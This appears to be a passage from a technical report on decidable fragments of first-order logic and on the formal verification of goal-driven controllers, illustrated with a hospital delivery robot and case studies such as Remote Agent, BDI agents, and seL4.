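$$\forall r\,\forall t\,\big(\mathit{Theatre}(r)\wedge \mathit{Occupied}(r,t)\rightarrow\neg\,\mathit{Listed}(r,t)\big)$$

If the theatre requirement fails, it fails for some room $a$ at some moment $b$. Then $a$ is a theatre, somebody is in it at $b$, and the robot enters it at $b$. Substituting $a$ and $b$ into the first rule gives $\mathit{Listed}(a,b)$, and substituting them into the second gives $\neg\mathit{Listed}(a,b)$. This is a contradiction, so the requirement follows from the rules.

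The program checked only one room and one moment, but the result holds for hospitals of any size. If a large hospital were a counterexample, we could delete everything from it except $a$ and $b$. Rules that begin with "for all" stay true when we remove objects, so what remained would still be a counterexample. In general, the program needs one object for each "there exists" and each named constant. With $k$ objects, a rule with $n$ universal variables has at most $k^n$ instances. Once the program writes these out, the problem is propositional.

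A function symbol can break this method. Suppose that every request the robot handles leads to a follow-up request, which $\mathit{next}$ names:

$$\forall x\,\big(\mathit{Request}(x)\rightarrow \mathit{Request}(\mathit{next}(x))\big).$$

Starting from a request $r_0$, the program has to substitute $r_0$, $\mathit{next}(r_0)$, $\mathit{next}(\mathit{next}(r_0))$, and so on without end. The function $s$ caused the same problem in the formula for the two-counter machine. Rewriting the rule as "for every request there exists a follow-up request" doesn't help, because it puts "exists" after "for all".

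Some functions are harmless, however. If each delivery leads to a request for a signature and the request leads to nothing further, the list stops after two objects. *Paxos Made EPR* (Padon, Losa and colleagues, 2017) uses this observation (EPR, for "effectively propositional", is another name for the class). The paper draws an arrow from one kind of object to another whenever a function or a "for all … there exists" leads from the first to the second. As long as the arrows form no cycle, the program generates finitely many objects and the formula remains decidable.

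They applied this to Paxos, a family of protocols that lets unreliable computers agree on a decision. Some researchers had conjectured that decidable logics were too restrictive to be useful, and Paxos seemed a hard case because the number of computers is unlimited and the usual proofs count majorities and compare numbers. Padon and colleagues replaced the numbers with a bare ordering and the majorities with abstract sets, then broke the remaining cycles by adding new relations, much as $\mathit{Given}$ simplified the rule about allergies. They proved that computers running Paxos never decide on different values, and proved the same for five variants.

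Their method doesn't make safety decidable for all systems. The language in which they describe protocols can still express any computation, even when they restrict its formulas to the decidable class. What becomes decidable is the check on an invariant, a condition that a person supplies and that should hold at every moment. For an invariant $I$ and a safety property $P$, the program checks that

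- $I$ is true at the start,
- every step from a state satisfying $I$ leads to another state satisfying $I$, and
- $I$ implies $P$.

The induction proof about the robot's table followed the same pattern. If the invariant fails a check, the program always finds a finite example of the failure, which a person can use to correct the invariant or the design.

### Two variables, or a guard on every quantifier

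The robot may still need rules of the form "for every … there exists". Two other fragments allow them. The two-variable fragment permits only $x$ and $y$, though a formula may use each of them repeatedly. For example, "every charging dock is next to a room that is next to a theatre" seems to need three variables, but $x$ can serve twice:

$$\forall x\,\big(\mathit{Dock}(x)\rightarrow\exists y\,(\mathit{Next}(x,y)\wedge\exists x\,(\mathit{Next}(y,x)\wedge \mathit{Theatre}(x)))\big).$$

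The guarded fragment allows any number of variables but requires a guard for each quantifier. A guard is an atomic statement that contains all the free variables of the formula it introduces, so the formula only concerns objects that are related to each other. The theatre requirement belongs to both fragments because it has only two variables and $\mathit{Occupied}(r,t)$ can be its guard.

The delivery requirement is in neither fragment as it stands. It has four variables, and no single predicate in "there exists a later moment $u$ at which the robot delivers $m$ to $p$" contains $p$, $m$, $t$ and $u$ together. A programmer can repair this with a new predicate $\mathit{Fulfils}(m,p,t,u)$, meaning that the delivery of $m$ to $p$ at $u$ fulfils the prescription made at $t$:

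$$\forall p\,\forall m\,\forall t\,\big(\mathit{Prescribed}(m,p,t)\rightarrow\exists u\,(\mathit{Fulfils}(m,p,t,u)\wedge t\le u)\big).$$

This version is guarded, but the robot can't also have the rule that "earlier than" is transitive, because no guard covers all three moments. The two-variable fragment can't express transitivity either, though both fragments can state that every moment has a later one. Bernays–Schönfinkel formulas can state that the order is transitive, but not that every moment has a later one. Being able to state both makes it possible to describe an infinite world. Each fragment rules out one of the two, and so excludes part of the formula about moments in time that had no finite counterexample.

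In the two-variable fragment, every satisfiable formula has a model whose size is at most exponential in the length $n$ of the formula. In the guarded fragment, the bound is doubly exponential, of the order of $2^{2^n}$. Much of the research on decidability now concerns variants of these two fragments, according to *Algebraic classifications for fragments of first-order logic and beyond* (2020).

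Kieroński, Rudolph and Šimkus (2026), in *The Triguarded Fragment*, combine the two. They require guards only for formulas with three or more free variables. This lets a robot hold the rule that any two wards are joined by a route that avoids the theatres:

$$\forall x\,\forall y\,\big(\mathit{Ward}(x)\wedge \mathit{Ward}(y)\rightarrow\exists z\,(\mathit{Route}(z,x,y)\wedge \mathit{AvoidsTheatres}(z))\big).$$

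The combined fragment is decidable only if its formulas make limited use of the equals sign, even though both original fragments are decidable with equality. Engineers therefore can't assume that combining two decidable fragments will produce a decidable one.

### Description logics

Description logics are languages for organising knowledge about categories and the relations between pairs of things. People use them to build ontologies, which are formal vocabularies for subjects such as medicine or geography, and efficient software exists for reasoning in them. A hospital could write

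$$\mathit{ControlledDrug}\sqsubseteq\exists\,\mathit{storedIn}.\mathit{LockedCabinet},$$

which means that every controlled drug is stored in some locked cabinet. From this and the fact that morphine is a controlled drug, the software can infer that morphine is in a locked cabinet, even if nobody has recorded which one.

Kieroński and colleagues explain that many description logics are decidable because their sentences translate into the two-variable fragment, the guarded fragment or both. The translations use predicates with at most two places, which limits the computation that guarded reasoning needs. But they point out that mainstream description logics can't express some simple two-variable sentences, such as their example "every country either borders or is detached from every sea". A hospital using one of these logics couldn't express the rule "every robot is either cleared for or barred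 from every door" either.

### Arithmetic with a fixed meaning

A controller also has to reason about quantities. The restriction here is different because the symbols have a fixed meaning, so the controller checks whether a sentence is true of the actual numbers rather than under every interpretation.

Linear integer arithmetic, also called Presburger arithmetic, covers whole numbers with addition and comparison but no multiplication of one variable by another. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger showed that an algorithm can decide any statement in it, including statements with quantifiers. The robot can use it for a rule such as "the boxes on board plus the boxes being loaded never exceed 40". The robot can't use it to calculate a total weight from the number of boxes and the weight per box if both are unknown, because that requires multiplying two variables, and allowing such multiplication makes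 whole-number arithmetic undecidable.

Linear arithmetic can describe any single step of a two-counter machine, since each instruction adds or subtracts 1 or tests for 0. But it can't express, for every such machine, that the machine eventually halts, because the decision procedure for linear arithmetic would then solve the halting problem.

Real arithmetic, surprisingly, allows multiplication and is still decidable. Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that removes the quantifiers one at a time, replacing each formula with an equivalent one that has fewer. Suppose the robot is moving at speed $v\ge 0$, can slow down at a rate $b>0$, and is a distance $d$ from a theatre door. It stops in time exactly when it stays within $d$ at every moment $t$ of braking:

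$$\forall t\,\Big(0\le t\wedge bt\le v\rightarrow vt-\tfrac12 bt^2\le d\Big)\iff v^2\le 2bd.$$

The left side covers infinitely many moments, while the right side is a comparison that a small processor can make as the robot moves. Tarski's method can't handle a rule that requires a wheel to make a whole number of turns, because a formula that picked out the whole numbers among the reals would bring back whole-number multiplication and make the logic undecidable.

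Mixing arithmetic with predicates about the ward can also make a logic undecidable. Quantified linear integer arithmetic, for example, becomes undecidable if beds have numbers and the robot adds just one predicate without a fixed meaning, such as "bed $n$ is contaminated". Engineers can sometimes avoid mixing the two by splitting a proof between separate decidable logics. *Verification of Threshold-Based Distributed Algorithms by Decomposition to Decidable Logics* (2019) does this for proofs about protocols, using the Bernays–Schönfinkel class and a decidable logic for the sizes of sets.

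### What each logic costs

The table compares these logics by the worst-case complexity of deciding them and by the rules the robot can use as beliefs. EXPTIME is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in time exponential in some power of the input length. For problems in NEXPTIME, the exponential-time analogue of NP, an algorithm can check a proposed solution in exponential time. 2EXPTIME allows doubly exponential time. "Complete" marks the hardest problems in a class.

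| Logic | Restriction | Worst-case cost | A rule it can state | A rule it can't state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional | No quantifiers | NP-complete | If theatre 2 is occupied, the robot doesn't enter theatre 2 | The same for every theatre, however many there are |
| Bernays–Schönfinkel | "Exists" before "for all", no functions | NEXPTIME-complete | The robot never enters an occupied theatre | Every request leads to another request |
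| Two-variable | Only $x$ and $y$ | NEXPTIME-complete | Every request leads to another request | Any two wards are joined by a route that avoids theatres |
| Guarded | A guard for every quantifier | 2EXPTIME-complete, or EXPTIME-complete if predicates have a limited number of places | A later delivery fulfils every prescription | "Earlier than" is transitive |
| Description logics | Categories and relations between pairs | EXPTIME for many standard ones | Every controlled drug is in a locked cabinet | Every robot is either cleared for or barred from every door |
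| Linear integer arithmetic | No multiplication of variables | At least doubly exponential; NP-complete without quantifiers | Boxes on board plus boxes being loaded never exceed 40 | Total weight is the number of boxes times the weight of each |
| Real arithmetic | Real numbers only | Doubly exponential with the usual methods | The robot can always brake before the door | The wheel makes a whole number of turns |

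These figures describe the hardest formulas of each length, and many practical formulas are far easier. But exponential running time can keep a robot from getting an answer within its two seconds, just as undecidability can, because a decidable query could still take a thousand years.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The running time expected for the first row of the table changed in October 2026. 3-SAT is a standard form of propositional satisfiability. Its formulas are lists of clauses joined by "and", and each clause joins three statements or their negations by "or". Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. The hypothesis was that for some constant $c>0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ on formulas with $n$ variables.

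OpenAI refuted it with an AI-generated algorithm and a proof that a computer has checked. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time on a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses as

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\;2^{O\left(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

The exponent still grows with $n$, but more slowly than any fixed fraction of $n$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains an independent refutation. An internal Claude model had found the refutation's core algorithm without human input.

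The discovery won't speed up the hospital robot. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination of values unless the formula has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The rules about medicines and allergies need only about 35,000 variables. Practical solvers instead guess values for some variables and, whenever a guess leads to a contradiction, record a new clause that rules out the same mistake. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new algorithm will beat these solvers.

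The refutation also doesn't affect the proven hardness of the richer fragments. A theorem from the 1960s shows that some problems solvable in exponential time have no substantially faster algorithm, and its proof doesn't depend on any hypothesis about 3-SAT. It implies that no algorithm can decide the two-variable fragment, the Bernays–Schönfinkel class or the guarded fragment in polynomial time. This would hold even if P = NP, in which case propositional satisfiability would have a polynomial-time algorithm. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) reported that whether P = NP was still an open question in early December 2026.

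### First-order agents with a bounded number of facts

A designer can also limit how much the agent keeps track of at any one time, instead of limiting the formulas as the fragments so far do. The best-developed version of this idea uses the situation calculus, a form of predicate logic for describing action. Golog, the robot programming language mentioned in the first section, is based on it.

A situation is a history of actions, starting from $S_0$, in which nothing has happened yet. The situation that results from performing action $a$ in situation $s$ is written $do(a,s)$. A fluent is a predicate that can change from one situation to another, such as $\mathit{At}(x,l,s)$, which is true when item $x$ is at location $l$ in situation $s$. For each type of action, an axiom states when the action is possible. For each fluent, another axiom states when it is true after an action. For example,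 an item is at $l$ if the action just put it there, or if it was already there and the action didn't remove it.

Verification in the situation calculus is undecidable in general, because the actions can go on forever and keep involving new objects. *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi, 2015) proves that it becomes decidable if there is a fixed limit $b$ on how many facts each fluent contains in any situation the agent can reach. Its example is a warehouse robot with $k$ storage locations and a shipping dock. Each place holds at most one item, so at most $k+1$ facts about item positions are true at once, even though infinitely many different items may pass through the warehouse over time.

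The proof replaces this infinite system with a finite one. What happens next depends on which items are where, not on their names. If the robot ships a crate of gloves from shelf 1 and puts a crate of masks in its place, the pattern of facts stays the same and only one name changes. Two shelves and a dock can each be full or empty, so there are only $2^3=8$ patterns. To follow a particular item from one state to the next, the construction gives names to the items present and reuses a name after its item has left. Because the number of facts is bounded, a bounded stock of names is enough, so the construction produces finitely many states. A program can then examine all of them, and any property it establishes for the finite system also holds for the infinite one, provided the property can be stated in the proof's language for properties.

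That language is rich enough to express, for example, that the robot can always eventually empty the warehouse, or that an item at the dock can always leave it in the next step. An item on a shelf cannot always leave it in the next step, because the dock and all the other shelves may be full, but the robot can always clear a shelf in two steps. The result still holds if the verifiers know only part of the initial situation. In the worst case, the time needed is exponential in $b$, and the problem is EXPTIME-complete.

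The bound may come from the world, as with beds in a ward, or from the design. De Giacomo and colleagues describe a device that takes no more photos once its memory is full, and a robot that deletes an object's recorded location unless it sees the object again within a set number of steps. Given an initial situation within the bound, an algorithm can check whether every later situation will stay within it. But if the initial situation is described by an arbitrary first-order formula, no algorithm can always tell whether that situation is within the bound.

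The restriction rules out some useful questions and rules. Once an object has left, the system treats it as new if it returns, so the warehouse's owners can't ask in this language whether a particular item the robot has shipped could ever come back. In the hospital, the rule "never give penicillin to a patient who reacted badly to it on any earlier stay" requires a permanent list of such patients, which breaks the bound because it grows without limit. The programmers could cap the list or delete old entries, but then the robot might give penicillin to somebody whose reaction isn't on the list.

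Bounded theories are one of several decidable classes. *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments* (2024) lists others for Golog programs, including some that describe their worlds in the two-variable fragment with counting. Verification is also decidable for such programs if the axioms for the effects of actions contain no quantifiers, or if no fluent's changes depend on that same fluent, either directly or through other fluents.

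### Planning

A controller has to find plans as well as check them. In propositional planning, a state is a list of which facts are true, and each action has preconditions and makes some facts true or false. With $n$ facts there are at most $2^n$ states, so a search must finish. But with 300 facts there can be more states than atoms in the observable universe, and the shortest plan can be exponentially long.

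The problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems solvable with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. To find out whether the robot can get from state $A$ to state $B$ in at most $2^n$ steps, a program can try each possible halfway state in turn and check whether the robot can complete each half in at most $2^{n-1}$ steps. It splits the halves in the same way until single steps remain. This uses little memory because the program stores only about $n$ halfway states at a time instead of a complete plan. Researchers expect PSPACE-complete problems to need exponential time, but nobody has proved it.

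In hierarchical task planning, the robot starts with a task, such as "prepare the ward for the night", instead of a final state to reach. Its programmers supply methods for breaking each task into smaller ones until only basic actions remain. Many practical planners work this way because people also describe their work as tasks made up of smaller tasks. In the 1990s Kutluhan Erol, James Hendler and Dana Nau proved that whether a plan exists is undecidable in general, even when the facts are propositional and therefore finite in number.

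The difficulty arises when a task can reappear among its own subtasks, so the list of pending tasks can grow without limit. The proof uses two such tasks. Each can expand into any string that its grammar allows, with one action for each letter. The actions' preconditions force the robot to alternate between the two strings and match them letter by letter. A plan exists exactly when the two grammars have a string in common, and no algorithm can decide whether they do for every pair of grammars.

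Planning becomes decidable again if no task can reappear within its own expansion, or if the subtasks in every method have a fixed order, so that the robot can't interleave two expansions. A fixed limit on the number of pending tasks also makes planning decidable, for the same reason that the bound on facts does. In the bounded situation calculus, the existence of a plan is one of the properties that the program can verify.

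### Do general goals survive?

Decidable logics can arguably still express the goals a controller needs. Three of the decidable fragments can express the theatre requirement, even though it covers every room and every moment. Adding one predicate was enough to make the delivery requirement guarded. A bounded agent can serve an endless succession of patients, and Paxos fits a logic that some experts had expected to be too weak. Every real controller also has finite memory, so what it can keep track of is already limited.

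*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) claims more broadly that definitions of AI can avoid the technical problems of infinite sets by using only finite ones, which are adequate for a finite universe. But by Trakhtenbrot's theorem, predicate logic remains undecidable over finite sets unless their size has a known limit, and a limit large enough for the whole universe would make the search hopelessly long.

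The opposing answer is that a hospital manager who sets the robot's goals doesn't know which fragment it uses, and will sooner or later combine things that the fragments keep apart, such as quantities, an order in time and a permanent record of patients. No program can translate every formula into a decidable fragment while preserving whether it is valid, because that would decide predicate logic. Somebody has to find the right rewording case by case. Padon and colleagues call this the most creative part of their method, even though they were working on well-understood protocols rather than a manager's unpredictable requests.

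The two answers use "general" in different senses. A rule can be general because it covers an unlimited number of patients, rooms and moments, and decidable fragments can express many such rules. A controller can be general because it accepts any rule written in predicate logic, which no decidable fragment allows. The argument's first premise is plausible only for a controller that is general in the second sense, while the hospital's two requirements are general in the first.

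A designer can also combine the approaches. A program can easily tell whether a formula belongs to a given fragment, since this depends only on how the formula is written. The robot could guarantee a definite answer for goals inside the fragment. For any other goal, it could either ask the manager to rephrase the goal or try a time-limited search that may return "unknown".

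## How have goal-reasoning controllers been verified in practice?

Engineers began proving properties of goal-driven controllers in the 1990s. Most of them kept the controller finite so that a program could explore everything the controller might do. People verifying other critical software have instead worked in logics that no algorithm can decide. They used to write the proofs by hand, but AI systems now write many of them.

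### Remote Agent

In May 1999 a program called Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, a NASA probe. Ground staff usually send a spacecraft long sequences of low-level commands, but they gave Remote Agent goals. Its three parts were a planner that turned each mission goal into a schedule of tasks, an Executive that carried out the schedule by commanding the spacecraft's systems, and Livingstone, which diagnosed faults and suggested repairs.

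*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how their group at NASA's Ames Research Center examined part of the Executive two years before the flight. They used model checking, which automatically explores all reachable states of a model to test a property. The part they examined stops tasks from interfering with each other. One task may need the camera on while another needs it off, so a task has to lock a condition before trying to bring it about. A background process called the daemon wakes when something changes and compares the table of locks with a database of what is true on board.

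The code was about 3,000 lines of LISP. The group rewrote it by hand as a 500-line model with only a few tasks and conditions, so that the number of states stayed small. This took about twelve person-weeks, and the checking took another week. They tested two properties. The first is that a task releases all its locks before it ends. The second is that if a locked condition fails, every task that depends on it eventually hears about it:

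$$\Box\,(\mathit{broken}\rightarrow\Diamond\,\mathit{informed}).$$

Here □ means "at every moment from now on" and ◇ means "at some moment from now on".

SPIN, the model checker, explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states in different versions of the model, and never needed more than about 20 seconds. The group found five errors. One broke the first property, three broke the second, and the fifth only made some code run twice. The four serious errors all arose when processes took turns in an order nobody had expected. In one of them, the daemon went through these steps:

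1. Compare the lock table with the database.
2. Check a counter to see whether anything has changed in the meantime.
3. If nothing has changed, go to sleep until the next signal.

If a change happens between steps 2 and 3, the daemon has already decided to sleep, so it misses the signal. The group recommended making the two steps uninterruptible.

Remote Agent took control of the probe on the morning of Monday 17 May 1999. By 7 a.m. on Tuesday it had achieved 70% of its objectives, but then the Executive stopped. Two processes were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. One had checked for new events, found none, and then missed one that arrived just before it went to sleep. The daemon had contained the same error, but programmers wrote this code after the 1997 check. More than 300 hours of testing on the flight testbed had not triggered it. The ground team found the cause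 the same day, and on Friday Remote Agent completed the remaining objectives in a six-hour run.

The Ames group, which had the source code but didn't know where the fault was, then challenged itself to find it. Some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and others modelled them in Java without being told what to look for. By Sunday morning a tool called Java PathFinder had reported the deadlock. The test wasn't fully blind, because people on both sides recognised the pattern from 1997.

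The episode is good evidence that model checking finds errors that testing misses. It is weaker evidence about verifying a controller that reasons about goals, because the group had checked the software that ran tasks and not the planner that chose them. They also hadn't proved that their simplified model kept all the errors in the original code, so finding no errors in the model would have guaranteed little about the code.

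One of their simplifications, limiting the event counter, bears directly on undecidability, because unlimited counters allow a two-counter machine to compute anything computable. The counter could grow without limit in the LISP code, but in the Java model it returned to 0 after 2. The group later built a tool that replaces unlimited counters with yes-or-no facts, such as whether two counts are equal, and uses an automatic prover to ensure that the simplified program still covers everything the original can do.

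Livingstone was easier to check because its engineers described the spacecraft in a restricted language. In *Towards Automatic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Simmons, Pecheur and Srinivasan present a program that translates such descriptions into a model checker's input, replacing weeks of modelling by hand. The description of Deep Space 1, several thousand lines long, still contained several minor bugs after extensive testing. Descriptions of two mobile robots, which had been tested much less, contained serious bugs, including modes that the robot could never enter.

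Simmons and his co-authors also translated programs that break a robot's tasks into subtasks, but their translation couldn't handle loops or tasks that call themselves. Self-calling tasks also make hierarchical planning undecidable.

### Checking a BDI agent

Fisher's group checks the part of the system that makes decisions. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) explains the method with a robot that searches a grid for a person buried under rubble. The paper's experiments date from about 2013.

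Verification begins with the agent's program, which is a list of plans. Each plan has a triggering event, a condition on the agent's beliefs, and a list of things to do. Roughly, one plan applies when the robot's goal is to finish the search and it believes that it is at a square with nobody there and that another square remains unchecked. The robot then records the current square as empty and moves to the unchecked one.

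Next they model the environment. They read the program to find out which inputs it can receive, then let the environment supply any of them at any time, rather than simulating an earthquake site. The rescue robot's sensor either reports a person or doesn't, so the checker follows both possibilities whenever the robot consults the sensor. With $n$ independent yes-or-no inputs, it may have to follow $2^n$ possibilities each time.

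They then write a property in a logic that combines □ and ◇ with operators for what the agent believes, wants and intends. With $\mathbf{B}$ for "the robot believes that", one property is

$$\Box\,\big(\mathbf{B}\,\mathit{can\_leave}\rightarrow(\mathbf{B}\,\mathit{found}\vee\mathbf{B}\,\mathit{area\_empty})\big).$$

It means that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty.

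Finally, the checker explores every possible run. It extends a later version of Java PathFinder, which executes the program itself instead of translating it into a model. At each choice, the checker saves the program's state, follows one branch, and returns later for the others. It reports any run that violates the property. This is slower than checking a simplified model, but it avoids the risk that the model doesn't match the program.

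The result can then serve as a step in a longer proof. The checker established that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. If we also assume that the sensor reports a person exactly when one is in the robot's square, that the robot is always where it believes it is, and that the person stays still, it follows that the robot eventually finds the person. The proof fails without the last assumption, because a person who moves between squares might never be in the same one as the robot.

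The logic for stating properties has no quantifiers, so "every square" here is shorthand for the nine statements that Dennis and colleagues wrote out for a three-by-three grid. The method also assumes that the program can reach only finitely many states. On an endless grid, the robot would keep adding beliefs about empty squares, and the checker would never finish. The method therefore avoids undecidability as propositional logic does, by fixing the size of the world in advance.

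### The satellite agent

A larger case study concerned satellites that fly in formation. Engineers had written the agent without verification in mind, and had tested it in simulation and on a hardware test rig. The agent calls a separate module for a plan to reach its place in the formation and passes the plan to a conventional controller. If a thruster's fuel line breaks, the agent switches to another.

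Dennis and colleagues checked the agent on a dual-core laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory. These are some of their results:

| What they established | Thrusters that could break | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If planning and flying the plan both succeed, the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | None | 33 | 10 s |
| The same, if switching fuel lines always works and no fault forces the satellite to give up | One | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
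| If planning succeeds, the satellite eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | Three | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| If every satellite responds, a leader that believes they are in a square eventually believes they are in a line | None | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

Verification exposed situations that the tests had missed. For example, a satellite might learn that another thruster had broken after it had already abandoned a manoeuvre, or a thruster it had just repaired might break again. The programmers added plans for these cases.

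The table also shows how quickly the checking time grows. The property for three faulty thrusters is weaker than the one for a single faulty thruster, because it also holds if the satellite ends up knowing only that something is broken. The group couldn't check the stronger property for all three, because stating the extra assumptions made the problem too large. The checker explored only about one to seven states per second, far fewer than SPIN in 1997, because it had to run the agent's interpreter to reach each new state. A faster computer would shorten all these times, but each additional independent input can still double the number of branches.

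### Decisions and outcomes

An ordinary safety property has the form □¬*bad*, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace it with

$$\Box\,\mathbf{B}\,\neg\mathit{bad},$$

which means that at every moment the agent believes nothing bad is happening. For the hospital robot, the corresponding property might be that it never decides to enter a theatre it believes to be occupied.

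This guarantee is weak on its own. A robot that believes every theatre is always empty would satisfy it even if it wheeled its trolley into an operation. To rule that out, verifiers also have to show that the robot updates its beliefs from its sensor readings. Even then, they have proved only what the robot decides. As with the theatre proof, any conclusion about where it goes depends on its sensors and motors, and showing that it can brake in time requires a separate proof about physical motion.

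The group deliberately limited the theorem to the robot's beliefs and decisions. Verifiers could instead build a detailed model of the hospital and prove that the robot never enters an occupied theatre in it, but such a model contains many assumptions about the world that a reader of the theorem may not know about. With the narrower theorem, anyone who wants a conclusion about the world has to state the extra assumptions openly. That seems a good reason for the restriction, provided nobody then reports the result as a proof that the robot is safe.

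### What is left of general goals?

Fisher wants the agent to be as small as possible and leaves planning to other modules. In his interview with MIRI, he said that an agent's rules stay fairly easy to read as their number grows, but that the methods of proof don't scale as well. When Muehlhauser asked him to compare 100,000 rules with a probabilistic network of 100,000 nodes, he said he hoped a good logical language would reduce the rules to 1,000, or even 100.

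The satellite agent never examines the contents of a plan, so Dennis and colleagues could replace every plan with the single word "plan" during the checks, and their result holds whatever the planner produces. In that sense the agent is quite general, but its goals came from a short list of positions, such as "left", "middle" and "top right", and its programmers had written the rules for pursuing them. If a hospital manager gave such an agent a new kind of goal, somebody would have to write new rules and run the checker again.

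The result handles the hard reasoning by assuming that planning succeeds. If the planner works on an undecidable class of problems, no algorithm can tell in advance which requests it will answer. The group also checked a version that doesn't assume planning succeeds. In that version, if flying a plan always works, then either the satellite eventually believes it is in position, or it never believes it has a plan. This holds even if the planner runs forever.

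These case studies show that some controllers that pursue goals can be verified. They don't cover the harder case of a controller that accepts any goal in predicate logic and works out for itself whether a plan achieves it. The BDI agents match events to rules, so they never have to answer an arbitrary query $K\rightarrow\varphi$.

### Checking a plan again after it changes

A controller that learns creates another problem, because a proof about its plan may no longer apply once the plan changes. Diana Spears worked on this around 2000, when she published under the name Diana Gordon. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2011) represents each agent's plan as a finite automaton, a diagram of states connected by arrows for actions. Her example is a lander on another planet with two rovers that collect samples. Model checking establishes that the initial plans have the required properties. The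 agents then adapt their plans as conditions change and recheck them after every adaptation.

Some changes need no new check. For instance, deleting an action from a plan can't make an agent do anything new, so the deletion can't violate a ban. For other changes, checking only the part that changed is often enough. Suppose the hospital robot's plan lets it go from a corridor to ward 4, and it learns that it may visit the linen store instead and then continue as before. If the old plan included no forbidden rooms, the robot only has to check that the linen store isn't forbidden.

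Requirements that something eventually happen are harder to check. Suppose every alarm must eventually lead to a visit to the patient, and at a step where the old plan was to visit the patient, the robot learns that it may refill the water jug instead. That visit may have been the required response to an earlier alarm. Gordon gives a quick test that rejects any such change. The test never accepts a change that breaks the requirement, but it may reject a harmless one, for example when another visit follows anyway.

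She measured the time saved on three agents with randomly generated plans of 25 or 45 states each. With 45 states each, the agents have $45^3=91{,}125$ joint states, and with 12 joint actions the transition table has more than a million entries. For alarm-type requirements, a full check took 2,871 seconds on average (about 48 minutes) and the quick test took six millionths of a second, which is the half-billion-fold speed-up the paper is known for.

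In that comparison, the full check listed every violation, more than 12,500 per run on average, and each one set off a further search, whereas the quick test gives only a single verdict. Half of the quick test's verdicts were false alarms for the larger plans, and a third for the smaller ones. It also works for only one kind of change, made to a plan that all the agents share. When each agent had its own plan and a change could redirect any arrow, the best incremental method was about 8 times faster than a full check on alarm-type requirements and about 230 times faster on bans.

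False alarms are a limited problem because an agent can reject a change and try another, as Steinhardt suggested for AI systems that modify their own code. The agent can run the quick test on many changes in the time one full check takes. This also reduces the burden Jilk pointed out, that every revision needs a new proof. But the approach depends on learning being able to edit only a finite diagram, and not the program that checks it.

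In an interview with Muehlhauser, *Diana Spears on the safety of adaptive agents*, Spears called her test plans tiny compared with those that agents would typically use in the real world. She had always found it hard to scale logic-based methods to complex problems, and over her career she came to favour checks that run while the system is operating.

### seL4

Model checking makes the problem finite. Verifiers who don't want to do that can use interactive proof, in which a person or an AI supplies the main steps and a program checks them. Much of this work uses higher-order logic, which extends predicate logic by allowing "for all" and "there exists" to range over properties and functions as well as objects. A single statement of the principle of induction can then cover every property, whereas in predicate logic verifiers have to add a separate statement for each one, as in the theatre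 proof.

Higher-order logic contains predicate logic, so it is undecidable too. Unlike predicate logic, it also has no computer-checkable proof system that proves all its valid formulas under the standard interpretation, so Gödel's completeness theorem doesn't carry over. If undecidability made safety proofs impossible, verification in higher-order logic should be hopeless.

The best-known counterexample is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. A team in Sydney proved in higher-order logic that seL4's C code meets its specification. Their tool, Isabelle/HOL, lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. According to the seL4 Foundation's *The world's most highly assured and fastest operating system kernel*, the team removed the last "sorry" on 29 July 2009.

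Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, reports that the team wrote 200,000 lines of proof for the kernel's 8,500 lines of C, or more than 23 lines of proof for each line of code. The proof took 11 person-years, not counting reusable tools. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, puts the total at about 25 person-years, including design, programming and new research.

The proof rules out whole classes of failure, such as kernel crashes and reads beyond the end of an array. The team later proved that the specification enforces certain security properties. They also proved that the compiled program matches the C code, so users don't have to trust the compiler. The proofs now run to well over a million lines. In 2026 the seL4 Foundation reported a proof that, on 64-bit Arm processors, the kernel stops programs from obtaining information they aren't authorised to have.

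According to Heiser, the proofs apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core, and they assume that the start-up code, a little assembly code and the hardware work correctly. They also don't rule out information leaks through the timing of operations.

seL4 doesn't reason about goals, but it can support a controller that does. The proof about the hospital robot assumed that the reasoner and the prover can't change the table of permitted moves or command the motors directly. A kernel that provably keeps programs apart can justify much of that assumption, even if the reasoner is too complicated for anybody to verify. Such kernels are already in use. seL4 has protected autonomous aircraft for years, and the Chinese carmaker NIO has used it in production electric cars since 2024.

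The effort verification takes was a serious obstacle, however. Heiser states that it grows with the square of the length of the specification. If so, a specification ten times as long would need a hundred times the work, or about 1,100 person-years at the original rate. Splitting a system into independent modules helps, but seL4's functions depend on each other too much for that. This limit is only economic, though, and the economics have changed.

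### Proofs written by AI

At the end of 2025, AI systems could prove only a minority of the statements that arise in verifying ordinary software. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) describes AutoRocq, which works with the proof checker Rocq, formerly called Coq. AutoRocq proved 30.9% of a set of statements taken from C programs. It also proved 12 statements about memory management in the Linux kernel, where earlier systems had proved between 2 and 10.

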